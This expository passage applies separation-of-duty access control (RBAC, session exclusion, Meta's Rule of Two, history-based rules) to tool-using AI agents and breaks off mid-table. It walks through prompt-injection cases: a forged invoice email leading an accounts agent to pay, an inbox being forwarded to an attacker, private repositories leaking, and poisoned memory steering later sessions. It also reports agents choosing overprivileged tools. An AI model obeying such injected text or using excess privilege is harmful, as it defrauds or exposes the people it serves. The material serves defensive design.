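# Dynamic separation of duty as a model for the changing permissions of tool-using AI agents

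## What are roles, sessions and separation of duty, and why apply them to AI agents?

Dynamic separation of duty is a rule in computer access control. It lets one party hold permissions that would be dangerous together, but restricts which ones the party may use, depending on what else is active or what the party has already done. For example, a small firm might let its bookkeeper both enter invoices and approve payments, as long as she never approves an invoice she entered. Security researchers developed such rules for human employees in the 1980s and 1990s. Some now want to apply them to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal by calling software tools and using the results to choose each next step.

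### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

Most of the vocabulary comes from role-based access control (RBAC), in which an organisation assigns permissions to roles based on jobs, and then assigns people to those roles. A new accounts clerk gets the clerk's role and all the permissions the job needs. When she moves to another department, an administrator replaces her role and doesn't have to find and remove her old permissions one at a time.

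By the late 1990s many products offered some version of this, with little agreement on terms. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, published by Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues in August 2001, combined these versions for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines a permission as an approval to perform an operation on one or more protected objects, such as appending a row to a database table. A role is a job function, which the computer treats as a named set of permissions. A user is a human being, though the paper mentions that this definition could be extended to machines, networks or "intelligent autonomous agents", which it leaves out for simplicity.

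Two relations tie these sets together:

- User assignment, UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES. The pair (u, r) is in UA when user u holds role r.
- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ PRMS × ROLES. The pair (p, r) is in PA when role r includes permission p.

Roles have a many-to-many relationship with both people and permissions. One person can hold several roles, several people can share a role, and the same permission can belong to more than one role. The organisation draws up its list of roles and their permissions, which we call the role catalogue, in advance.

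A session is a period in which one user works with a chosen subset of their roles switched on. It can activate only roles that UA gives to its user, and it makes available the union of what those active roles contain:

avail_session_perms(s) = ⋃ assigned_permissions(r), taken over every r in session_roles(s)

Someone who holds five roles and activates one has only that role's permissions in that session. She still holds the other four, but they grant her no permissions until she activates them. Dynamic separation of duty depends on this distinction between holding a role and activating it.

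Roles are left switched off because of the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder put it that way in 1975, in a page of design principles that Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a university security course. They argued for it mainly because an error or accident can do no more harm than the privileges in force allow. Roles only approximate the principle. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) remarks that organisations settled for roles because no one could issue a person new permissions for every task. A clerk, for example, keeps all of the clerk role's permissions all day, whatever she is working on.

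### Why some tasks need two parties

Separation of duty requires at least two parties to complete a sensitive task, whereas least privilege limits the permissions each party holds. Saltzer and Schroeder's list includes an early form of the idea, called "separation of privilege". A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because the owner can give the keys to different holders, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. Their examples are a bank safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. They included "distinct programs" among the possible key-holders, along with people and organisations, so software has counted as a possible second party since the principle entered computing.

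In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson applied the principle to ordinary business. They split a purchase into four steps: authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorising the payment. If a different person performs each step, the company's records should match what happened unless some of those people conspire. Someone who can perform every step can order from a company that does not exist and pay it for goods that never arrive. The protection comes from comparing records made by different people, so it weakens as soon as one person writes two of them.

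Ferraiolo and colleagues similarly say the purpose is to make fraud and major errors impossible without collusion. To make collusion less likely, an organisation gives the separate steps to people with different skills or divergent interests. A second person who looks at the delivery note can catch an honest mistake as well as a forged invoice.

Static separation of duty restricts which roles a person may hold together. If one role is for requesting spending and another is for approving it, nobody may hold both. Dynamic separation of duty lets the same person hold both roles but restricts which of them she may use, and when.

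The static rule is simpler and stricter, but it may be unworkable in an office of three people. Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend the dynamic rule because it is flexible and supports least privilege, since a permission lapses when the duty that required it ends. Their version limits which roles can be active together in a single session. Other versions consider what a user has already done. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a study of authority in agent systems, traces this approach to papers by Sandhu in 1988 and by Simon and Zurko in 1997.

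### What an agent does between the request and the result

An agent works in a loop. The developer gives the model a goal and a list of tools, each with a name and the arguments it takes. The model produces a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with particular arguments. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the context window, the text the model works from. The model then produces another call from the longer text, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) stresses this repeated exchange between the agent and its model, in which the agent may fetch new material many times within one task.

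The loop can include a monitor, software outside the model that examines each proposed tool call and allows or blocks it before the tool runs. The rules of separation of duty would sit in the monitor, where no text in the context window can rewrite them.

That protection matters because of prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in something like an email or a web page and wrongly follows it as an instruction. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), this happens because a language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in the sequence marks which parts are the developer's instructions and which are only data.

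Zhou and Zhang (2026), in their November survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give an example in which a user asks an assistant to send a summary to Alice. The assistant may use a trusted directory to find Alice's address, because the user has already permitted sending the summary to her. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy Bob as well, following it would require a new permission, which a document has no authority to grant. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, describe the same case as an attempt to use data as authority. They conclude that the remedy belongs in the authorisation layer and should not depend on making the model harder to fool.

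Models have become much harder to fool. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, against 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. These results are less reassuring for an agent that reads mail from anyone, since an attacker can try more than fifteen times and a payment is hard to reverse. Limits on permissions also limit the damage from mistakes that no attacker caused, which prompt injection tests do not measure.

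### Why a fixed set of permissions is too large

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the code-hosting service. With a common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools in every repository its user can reach, and 16 of those tools can write. If the user wants only a summary of one repository's open issues, two tools that read from that repository are enough. The extra access is dangerous. In a reported attack cited in the paper, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish the contents.

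A token limited to reading the one repository would have stopped the attack. But the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the task after that may involve a different repository. The assistant could start with few permissions and ask the user to approve each new one. Users would then have to judge every request, and they mostly click yes. One vendor found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

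Zhou and Zhang explain that choosing the right set of permissions at the start of a task often fails because the agent's plan is still incomplete when the user states a goal and hands over authority. The agent may discover that it needs a certain file or a different tool only after it has seen the results of earlier steps. The first grant has to leave room for that discovery and still limit what the agent can do afterward.

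A less obvious difficulty in their survey is that the permissions a task needs depend on how the agent chooses to do it. Suppose an assistant must prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records on the user's own machine, or it can pull a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it includes, even though the first would have met the user's needs with less disclosure.

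In Wei and Xiong's account, RBAC assumed that code running under a role would behave as expected for that role, whereas an agent generates its own sequence of requests as it runs. One of Booth and colleagues' open questions to industry is how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions may not be fully predictable at deployment.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that developers are tempted to expose a broad set of tools at the outset because an agent is useful for its ability to improvise. The paper calls for least privilege at several levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step requires the tool it has selected, what arguments it passes, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent inherits. A role determines which tools are available, but it does little to establish whether using one of them is proper at a particular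 step, with a particular recipient and amount.

Agents also don't reliably pick the weaker tool when it would be enough. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most used more powerful tools unnecessarily, and did so more often after a weaker tool had failed. Parkinson and colleagues report that 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios. The better models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, stayed below 10%. The effect of failure matters more than the ranking, because newer models have replaced both of these and failed calls are routine in long tasks.

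Separation of duty is a natural candidate here, beyond least privilege in general, because much of the danger lies in combinations. Parkinson and colleagues point to the combination of private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside world. An agent with any two of these is much safer than an agent with all three, and inspecting a single call will not reveal the difference. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft warns that an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository can look low-risk at each connection and still be able to carry out a chain of actions that nobody authorised as a whole. It advises using different roles or different tools for reading and writing where a workflow includes both.

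### An accounts agent

A company might give an agent six tools to do the routine work of its accounts department. `read_inbox` returns messages from the shared accounts mailbox, including messages from strangers. `enter_invoice` creates a record of money owed. `verify_delivery` records that goods arrived. `authorise_payment` releases the money. `send_email` sends any text to any address, and `run_code` executes a program the agent has written, for instance to reconcile a spreadsheet. In this example, the payment system pays only when it finds an invoice, a delivery record and an authorisation.

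The company needs every one of these tools in an ordinary week, so it cannot simply remove the risky ones. It has to worry about what a single party could do with several of them.

| Tools in one party's hands | What that party could do alone |
|---|---|
| `enter_invoice`, `verify_delivery`, `authorise_payment` | Make up an invoice, confirm goods that never came, and pay |
| `enter_invoice`, `authorise_payment` | Inflate the amount owed for a real delivery, and pay it |
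| `verify_delivery`, `authorise_payment` | Pay a fraudster's invoice that a clerk entered in good faith |
| `read_inbox`, `send_email` | Pass confidential messages to an outsider |
| `read_inbox`, `run_code` | The same, if the program can reach the network |

The top row is the fraud Clark and Wilson describe, without the ordering step. With an agent, the fraudster does not need to work for the company. An outsider emails an invoice for goods nobody ordered and adds a line stating that the warehouse has confirmed delivery and that payment is overdue. If the agent believes this, it enters the invoice, records the delivery and authorises the payment. The agent has legitimate access to the tool used in each step, so a monitor that checked only for such access would allow all three calls.

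The leak needs only two tools. `read_inbox` brings in private data and untrusted text in the same call, so adding `send_email` completes the dangerous combination that Parkinson and colleagues describe. `run_code` is harder to classify, because what it can do depends on the machine it runs on. If that machine stores the password for the payment system, a short program can release money without calling `authorise_payment`.

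In RBAC terms, the company might define five roles: Invoice Clerk (`read_inbox` and `enter_invoice`), Goods Receiver (`verify_delivery`), Payment Approver (`authorise_payment`), Correspondent (`send_email`) and Analyst (`run_code`). A session corresponds most closely to one run of the agent with one context window. By the union formula, a run with both Invoice Clerk and Payment Approver active has all the permissions in the table's second row. Static separation would bar the agent from ever holding both roles, so the company would need another party for one of the two jobs. Dynamic separation would let the agent keep both roles but restrict when it could use them.

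## What does the RBAC standard's dynamic separation of duty prevent, and what does it let through?

Under the RBAC standard, the accounts agent could hold both the Invoice Clerk and Payment Approver roles but could not activate both in the same session. Researchers use "dynamic separation of duty" for several different rules, so "session-based exclusion" is a clearer name for this one. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) adopted this rule in 2004 as an optional part of its RBAC standard, which grew out of a proposal by Ferraiolo and colleagues.

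### The constraint and the cash drawer

An administrator writes each constraint as a pair (rs, n). Here rs is a set of roles, and n is a whole number that is at least 2 and no larger than the size of the set. No session may activate n or more roles from rs. If DSD is the collection of all such pairs, the formal definition is:

∀s ∈ SESSIONS, ∀(rs, n) ∈ DSD, ∀role_subset ⊆ rs: role_subset ⊆ session_roles(s) ⇒ |role_subset| < n

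In other words, any group of roles from rs that are all active in session s must have fewer than n members. Li, Byun and Bertino, in *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, give a shorter condition with the same meaning:

|session_roles(s) ∩ rs| < n

For the accounts agent, the company could choose rs = {Invoice Clerk, Goods Receiver, Payment Approver} and n = 2. Each session could then use only one of the three roles at a time. With n = 3, a session could use any two at once, including Invoice Clerk and Payment Approver, which is enough to inflate an invoice and pay it.

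The software applies the constraint when a user activates a role. It refuses to open a session whose default roles break a constraint, or to add a role that would break one. The check takes few resources because it needs only the list of currently active roles and no history.

Ferraiolo and colleagues give the example of a person who holds the roles Cashier and Cashier Supervisor. A supervisor acknowledges corrections to a cashier's open cash drawer, so someone with both roles active could acknowledge her own corrections. Under the constraint ({Cashier, Cashier Supervisor}, 2), she must drop Cashier before she activates Cashier Supervisor, and dropping it forces her to close the drawer. They argue that no conflict of interest arises as long as she never has both roles active at the same time.

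Much of the protection in this example comes from closing the drawer, but the formula counts only active roles. A system would still satisfy it if the cashier switched roles without closing the drawer. Similarly, an agent could drop Invoice Clerk halfway through a run and activate Payment Approver while every email it had read was still in its context window.

### One session or several

The 2001 proposal is inconsistent about whether the constraint applies across sessions. Its prose describes limits on the roles a user can activate "within or across" sessions, but its formula applies to each session separately. An employee could log in at two terminals, activate Invoice Clerk at one and Payment Approver at the other, and still satisfy the formula, because each session contains only one role from the set.

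An earlier NIST tool did cover this case. In *Formal Specification for Role Based Access Control User/Role and Role/Role Relationship Management* (1998), Gavrila and Barkley ruled out having two conflicting roles active at once "in the same session or different sessions". Their formula collects the active roles from all of a user's sessions into one set and forbids any conflicting pair in it. In their bank example, a teller may also have an account at the branch where she works, but she cannot act as teller and account holder at the same time, even from two machines. Gavrila later co-authored the 2001 proposal, which may explain the wider wording in its prose.

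Role hierarchies open another gap, because the standard lets a senior role inherit the permissions of a junior one. Suppose Senior Clerk inherits from Invoice Clerk, and Finance Manager inherits from Payment Approver. Li, Byun and Bertino point out that the standard's check covers only the roles a user has explicitly activated. A user could therefore activate Senior Clerk and Finance Manager together and use the permissions of Invoice Clerk and Payment Approver, which conflict, without activating either of them. Gavrila and Barkley's tool prevents this by extending each conflict to every role that inherits from either conflicting role.

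Neither version stops a user who takes the roles one after the other:

| What one user does | Formula of Ferraiolo and colleagues | Tool of Gavrila and Barkley |
|---|---|---|
| Activates both conflicting roles together in one session | Blocked | Blocked |
| Keeps two sessions open, with one role in each | Allowed | Blocked |
| Closes one session, then opens another with the other role | Allowed | Allowed |
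| Drops one role, then activates the other in the same session | Allowed | Allowed |

### The cross-session objection

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri argue in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* that session-based exclusion does not enforce separation of duty at all. Suppose a sensitive task needs the permissions of two roles that an administrator has made exclusive. A user can activate the first role in one session, do half the task, close the session, and then finish the task in a new session with the second role. She has then done alone a task that should have required two people, without violating the constraint.

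They also observe that every RBAC session belongs to exactly one user. A task that requires two users therefore takes at least two sessions, and a rule that applies within one session cannot establish how many people took part.

Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend dynamic separation of duty partly because it serves least privilege by limiting what a user can do at any one moment. They also present it as a way to handle conflicts of interest.

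The objection depends on the distinction between a policy and the mechanism meant to enforce it. A separation of duty policy sets the number of people a task must involve. Whether mutual exclusion between roles enforces that policy depends on which permissions the roles contain. If a single role includes every permission needed for a purchase, one person can complete the purchase alone, even if that role is mutually exclusive with others.

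Static rules have a similar weakness when permissions change in the middle of a task. In an example from Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, Bob places an order. An administrator then replaces his permission to order with permission to pay, and Bob pays for his own order without ever having held both permissions at once. They suggest clearing open orders before such a change, or keeping a history for them. An agent could run into this problem more often than Bob, because its permissions might change several times in an hour rather than once a year.

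*RBAC Standard Rationale* (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu, 2007) defends the standard on behalf of its designers, but against a different set of criticisms. Li, Byun and Bertino had proposed making sessions optional and accepting systems that allow only one active role per session. They had also described dynamic exclusion as a mechanism for least privilege. The reply also appeals to least privilege, arguing that without sessions all of a user's roles would always be active, which could violate it. The reply does not discuss the cross-session objection. The critique had not raised that objection, so the omission is not a concession, but the reply gives no argument that the constraint makes a task need two people.

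The reply does warn that if a system allows only one role at a time, an organisation may give each person several accounts, one per role, which causes problems for separation of duty and accountability. Even a rule that covered all of a user's sessions would fail if it treated one person's two accounts as two users.

The objection is correct about the formula as written. Session-based exclusion can still help where changing roles forces someone to close their current work, as with the cash drawer. But the constraint does not include that step, so the organisation has to build it into its own procedures.

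### The invoice office

Session-based exclusion also fits poorly with the way many offices divide their work. *A temporal-logic extension of role-based access control covering dynamic separation of duties* (Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr, 2003) takes its main example, a purchasing department, from a 1990 paper by Nash and Poland. Data entry clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify that the goods arrived and the price is right, and supervisors authorise payment.

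Nash and Poland say real offices seldom keep each kind of employee to one step. A purchasing officer with nothing else to do will enter invoices when there is a backlog, and a supervisor may verify a particularly complicated one. But clerks never authorise payments, officers never verify invoices they entered themselves, and supervisors never authorise payment on invoices they verified.

Under this policy, each person may therefore perform at most one of the three steps on any given invoice. A supervisor's earlier work on invoice A limits what she may do to it, but her work on invoice B does not.

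Suppose the office made verifying and authorising mutually exclusive roles. A supervisor who had verified invoice A would have to switch roles before authorising invoice B, although there is nothing wrong with verifying one invoice and authorising another. Once she had switched, the constraint would also let her authorise invoice A, which is what the office wants to prevent.

### Why better roles do not solve it

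Mossakowski and colleagues prove that standard RBAC cannot express the invoice policy, however carefully the roles are designed, as long as there are fewer roles than permissions.

The obvious first design gives the Supervisor role permission to enter, verify and authorise any invoice. RBAC tracks which roles are active but not which permissions people use. It can therefore only approximate the policy, by forbidding a user from activating roles that together permit two different operations on the same invoice. The Supervisor role permits this on its own, so nobody could ever activate it.

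The office therefore needs narrower roles. Suppose there are only two invoices, A and B. Three operations on two invoices make six permissions, and suppose the office has five roles. A supervisor must be able to perform any of the six operations, since she might turn out to be the person who enters, verifies or authorises either invoice. The proof then goes as follows:

1. For each of the six permissions, choose a role that she holds and that would let her use it. That makes six choices from five roles, so at least one role serves for two permissions.
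2. If both of those permissions concern the same invoice, such as entering A and verifying A, activating the role lets her perform two operations on A. That breaks the policy.
3. If they concern different invoices, the role might cover authorising A and authorising B. The policy allows her to verify A and authorise B, so she must be able to activate the role for verifying A and also the shared role. But the shared role lets her authorise A, so she can now verify and authorise the same invoice.

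A constraint making the two roles in step 3 exclusive would not help, because it would stop her from verifying invoice A and authorising invoice B, which the office allows. The same reasoning applies to any other pair of permissions on different invoices.

The underlying problem is that the policy concerns what a user has done, but an active role shows only what she could do. Rules that don't depend on the particular invoice avoid this problem. Mossakowski and colleagues confirm that ordinary RBAC can stop a user from having two conflicting roles active, which is enough for the cashier example.

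An office with 10,000 invoices would need 30,000 roles to fall outside the proof, which reasonably assumes that no office would create so many. The assumption is less secure for agents, because software could create three roles automatically whenever an invoice arrived. With a sixth role, the office in the small example could have one role per permission and make the three roles for each invoice mutually exclusive.

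Even then, the standard's constraint would not be enough. The rule that Mossakowski and colleagues propose covers all of a user's sessions, while the standard's formula covers one at a time. A user could also activate the role for verifying A, drop it, and then activate the role for authorising A. To prevent this, the system would have to keep track of the earlier activation. Mossakowski and colleagues solve this by adding a record of the operations that each session executes.

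### The Agents Rule of Two

The best-known rule of this kind for AI agents came from Meta, apparently without any reference to RBAC. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, advises that an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
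- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

This works like session-based exclusion, but with properties instead of roles. The set is {A, B, C} and n = 3, so any two properties may be active together, but not all three.

In Meta's example, an attacker uses a spam message to trick an email assistant into forwarding them the inbox. Removing any one property stops the attack. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

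The Rule of Two and separation of duty restrict the accounts agent differently. The Invoice Clerk role has all three properties by itself, because `read_inbox` brings A and B and `enter_invoice` adds C, so the Rule of Two would require human approval or narrower permissions. Goods Receiver and Payment Approver together have only B and C if neither reads untrusted text. The rule would therefore let one session confirm a delivery and pay for it, so a mistaken delivery record could lead directly to a payment. Meta states that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

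Meta requires supervision if an agent needs all three properties "without starting a new session (i.e., with a fresh context window)". An agent may therefore use all three without supervision if it divides them between sessions. This looks like the loophole that Li, Tripunitara and Bizri identified, but it is easier to defend for agents, because a dishonest clerk still remembers her plan after she logs out, whereas an injected instruction reaches the model through its context window, so discarding the window should discard the instruction too. Starting with an empty window serves the same purpose as closing the drawer does for the cashier, although it cannot correct a bad habit the model learned in training.

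Meta also permits some changes within a session. An agent can start with A and C, browse the internet, and then gain access to internal systems after its outside communication has been permanently turned off. This order works because the agent loses the ability to send data out before it can read private data. Turning off A instead would not help once the agent had read an attacker's web page, because the page would still be in the context window.

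Parkinson and colleagues therefore make the properties "sticky", meaning that a session keeps every property it has ever had, even after the permission that introduced it expires. In their worked example, an agent reads an injected instruction and then gains access to private code. That access ends shortly after minute 110, but at minute 125 the software still refuses to let the agent open a public pull request (a proposal to change a repository's code). The agent also cannot lose these properties by asking for a new session, because the software creates one only when the owner starts a task.

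Their rule is stricter than Meta's and would forbid the switch from A and C to B. That seems more cautious than necessary, because a closed outside connection can no longer leak anything, while text the agent has read can still influence it.

### What a new session inherits

Parkinson and colleagues assume that a session's context, memory and caches disappear when it ends. But many agents are built to save notes about their users and tasks for later sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes how one such agent, Hermes, copies its saved memory into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context window, whenever a session begins. If Hermes saved an instruction from a stranger's email on Monday, Tuesday's session would start with that instruction in its context.

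Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes what agents do in *MemHarmBench*. In one of their examples, an imported note tells an agent to name Harbor Clearing as the recipient in future expense summaries. The agent saves this as a rule, and the researchers delete the note. In a new session, the user asks for an ordinary summary of a report whose records name Northstar Travel, but the agent names Harbor Clearing instead.

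The researchers built 288 such cases and ran each three times on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Claude Code, using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When an agent had saved a rule from outside content, it followed the rule in the new session 59% to 76% of the time, depending on the system and model. On average, in 56% of these cases the agent made the attacker's choice while completing the user's task and showing no sign of trouble, so checking only whether the summary was complete would not have revealed the attack.

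These figures measure what happens after a bad rule gets into memory. They are much weaker evidence of how often one would get in, because the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the agent was prompted again if it had not saved the rule. Claude Code also kept other stored files between sessions, so memory may not account for the whole effect.

A smaller test better isolated the effect of memory. Claude Code, running the newer Claude Haiku 5.5, saw a web page where a seller's image contained a request to remember to rank the seller's option first. A new session then received the agent's saved memory but no conversation history, attachments or edited files. The agent followed the request in 40% of runs, compared with 2.5% when the image contained no request. When the request was in text instead, the rate was similar, at 42.5%.

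The effect also did not wear off quickly. Another test with Claude Code included four unrelated sessions between the attack and the final task. Among runs that had saved the rule, the share that followed it fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Other studies suggest that the problem is widespread but depends heavily on how the memory works. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models save false memories about their users, which could then affect later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026) compared several memory systems and found that attacks succeeded much more often on some than on others, though none was immune.

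Some evidence suggests that correct memories protect agents against false ones. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) gave agents correct, relevant memories before the attack. The share of successful injections fell to 25% for GPT-4o-mini, and for a Llama model the attack never succeeded, even when the false memory got in. Both models are now old, and a newly installed agent has no correct memories.

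The Rule of Two could block this route if saving a memory counted as changing state. An agent that had read strangers' emails in a private mailbox would then need approval before it saved anything. Meta's text is unclear on whether "change state" includes the agent's own notes. If it doesn't, an agent can follow the rule in every session and still pass an attacker's instruction from one session to the next.

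Even with memory turned off, an outsider's text could reach a later session through the agent's ordinary output. Suppose one session enters an invoice from an email, with a person approving the entry, and a fresh session later handles the payment. The second session may have A as well as B and C, even without access to the mailbox, because it has to read the invoice record, and the description field may contain the outsider's own words. Giving the two sessions to different agents would not help, since *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) shows that a team can break the Rule of Two even if no single agent does.

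Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a new session is not enough if it picks up the same properties. They call for a trusted step between sessions that cleans the information before passing it on. For invoices, this step could pass on only a supplier number from an approved list, an amount and a delivery reference, with no free text. That would remove the injected instruction, but an inflated amount would still get through. To catch it, the company would have to compare the invoice with a delivery record made by another party.

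## How can a permission depend on what has already been done?

To stop a supervisor from paying an invoice that she verified herself, a computer needs a record of who verified it. A paper form carries that record because everyone who deals with the form signs it. A database usually stores an invoice's current details and records who changed them in a separate log that the software granting permissions doesn't check. *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties* (Sandhu, 1988) proposed attaching a list of allowed steps to each object. As people perform the steps, the list becomes a history that the computer uses to decide who may do what next.

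We use "history-based separation of duty" for any rule that decides a request by what the same user has already done.

### A cheque that carries its own rules

Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, explains the idea with a cheque. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a clerk issues the cheque. The transaction control expression is:

prepare • clerk; approve • supervisor; issue • clerk

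Each term names a step and the role that may perform it. The steps must happen in this order, and a different person must perform each one. As the work proceeds, the computer replaces each role with a name:

| Step | At the start | After approval | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Any clerk | Tom | Tom |
| Approve | Any supervisor | Dick | Dick |
| Issue | Any clerk | Any clerk except Tom | Harry |

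If Tom tries to issue the cheque after Dick has approved it, the system blocks him because he prepared the voucher, even though he is a clerk and issuing cheques is a clerk's job. He can still issue a cheque for a voucher that another clerk prepared.

The notation can express more complicated policies. Ammann and Sandhu (1992), in *Implementing Transaction Control Expressions by Checking for Absence of Access Rights*, describe a cheque that needs three votes. A manager's approval counts as two votes and a supervisor's as one. They also mark steps that the same person must perform. For example, the project leader who requests goods must later agree to the purchase order, presumably because she can tell whether it still matches her request.

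A cheque passes through a dozen steps at most, so its history is short. A bank account may have thousands of debits and credits, and an office with a few dozen clerks could not find a new person for each one. Sandhu's solution lets people change an account only as a side effect of a step on a cheque or similar form, and enforces separation of duty on the form. Software teams often work this way, changing a shared repository only by approving a pull request.

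The account stores a few names, such as that of the supervisor who opened it. If Dick opened the account, the system can stop him from approving cheques drawn on it. So a record on one object can restrict what someone does to another object.

Strict rules can stall work when few people are available. Suppose a supervisor prepares a voucher during the clerks' lunch break, and no other supervisor is there to approve it. Sandhu would let a returning clerk take over responsibility for the preparation, without entering the data again, so that the supervisor could approve the voucher. Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, compare this to crossing out a signature and having someone else sign. They warn that if the rules don't allow this, people will borrow passwords. A second AI agent, however, might accept responsibility automatically. The record would then contain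 two names, although only one party had looked at the voucher.

### Checking that something is absent

Most access control checks whether a user has a certain permission and refuses access if the user lacks it. Dynamic separation of duty must also check that a certain record is absent. Harry may issue the cheque only if the system finds no entry showing that he prepared the voucher. Ammann and Sandhu point out that most earlier models could not express this test, and that Saltzer and Schroeder had made it a principle to base access on the presence of rights.

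The difference matters when records are lost. A system that loses its list of permissions refuses everyone, but one that loses its history treats all users as if they had done nothing yet, so Tom can issue a cheque for his own voucher.

Timing can cause a similar failure. If two clerks ask to issue the same cheque at once, and the system checks both requests before it records either, it could issue two cheques. Ammann and Sandhu prevent this by dividing each step into a beginning and an end. When one clerk begins to issue the cheque, the system removes the marker that would let another clerk begin. An agent that sends several tool calls at once needs similar protection.

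### Which past actions should count?

Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, compared the versions of separation of duty that researchers had proposed up to then. Besides session-based exclusion, they describe three kinds of dynamic rule:

- Object-based separation, which Nash and Poland introduced, stops a user from acting on an object that she has already acted on.
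- Operational separation stops a user from holding roles that together include every operation in a business task.
- The third rule lets a user's roles cover a whole task, but stops her from performing every operation in the task on the same object or collection of objects.

Simon and Zurko call the third rule "history-based". Since we use that term more broadly, we will call it the whole-task rule.

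To apply such rules, they imagine a three-dimensional matrix with one axis for principals (accounts or other identities the system recognises), one for actions and one for targets. A cell contains 1 if that principal has performed that action on that target, and 0 otherwise. With 50 principals, three actions and 10,000 invoices, the matrix would have 1.5 million cells. Nearly all would contain 0, so in practice software would store only the actions that happened.

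Some tasks also need their steps in a certain order. In Simon and Zurko's purchasing example, someone may approve an order only if a different person has created it. This one condition prevents the creator from approving the order and prevents anyone from approving an order before it exists.

A stricter version requires two different people to approve the order after it has been created, though either approver can go first. Simon and Zurko add a separate shipping step so that an order with only one approval can't go out. Anyone in the purchasing teams may ship the order, including its creator, because three people have already taken part. Object-based separation would stop the creator from shipping it, which illustrates why Simon and Zurko consider that rule too strict for some tasks.

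In *Specifying and Enforcing Constraints in Role-Based Access Control*, Crampton (2003) would leave the order of steps to the application, since a financial program is unlikely to issue a cheque that nobody has raised. This is reasonable for software with a fixed workflow. But an agent chooses its own next step, so either the monitor or the payment system has to check the order.

### The rules as formulas

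Mossakowski and colleagues write these rules in temporal logic, which adds symbols for past and future to ordinary logic. With small changes in notation, object-based separation is:

(exec(u, op, obj) ∧ op ≠ op′) ⇒ □ ¬auth(u, op′, obj)

The whole-task rule is:

(∀op′ ∈ OPS: op′ ≠ op ⇒ ◆ exec(u, op′, obj)) ⇒ ¬auth(u, op, obj)

The symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| u, obj | A user, and an object such as one invoice |
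| OPS | The operations the policy covers, such as enter, verify and authorise |
| op, op′ | Two operations from OPS |
| exec(u, op, obj) | User u is performing op on obj now |
| auth(u, op, obj) | User u may perform op on obj now |
| ∧, ¬, ⇒ | "And", "not", and "if … then" |
| ∀op′ ∈ OPS | For every operation op′ in OPS |
| □ | Now and at every later time |
| ◆ | At some time up to now |

Both formulas apply at all times, to every user and object. The first means that once a user performs one operation on an object, she may never perform a different one on it. The second means that a user who has performed every operation but one on an object may not perform the last one.

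If OPS contains only two operations, the formulas have the same effect, because performing one operation leaves only the other. If it contains three, the whole-task rule lets a user perform any two.

Neither formula stops a user from repeating the same operation. One supervisor could give both approvals an order needs, or an agent could authorise a payment again because its first call seemed to fail. Simon and Zurko's two-approval policy therefore separately requires that the user has not already approved the order.

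Mossakowski and colleagues first wrote the rules using only exec, stating that no user ever performs a forbidden combination. They then changed the conclusions to use auth, so that the history affects permission directly. A monitor needs the second form because it has to decide before the tool runs.

### Four actions under five rules

Suppose the accounts agent tries four actions in this order:

1. It enters invoice A.
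2. It authorises payment of invoice A.
3. It verifies the delivery for invoice A.
4. It verifies the delivery for invoice B, which a clerk named Ben entered.

The agent switches roles between actions, and a refused action does not change the history. Under operational separation, the agent could not hold all three roles, so in that row the company has given it only Invoice Clerk and Payment Approver. In the last row, the required order is enter, verify, authorise.

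| Rule | 1. Enter A | 2. Authorise A | 3. Verify A | 4. Verify B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session-based exclusion | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
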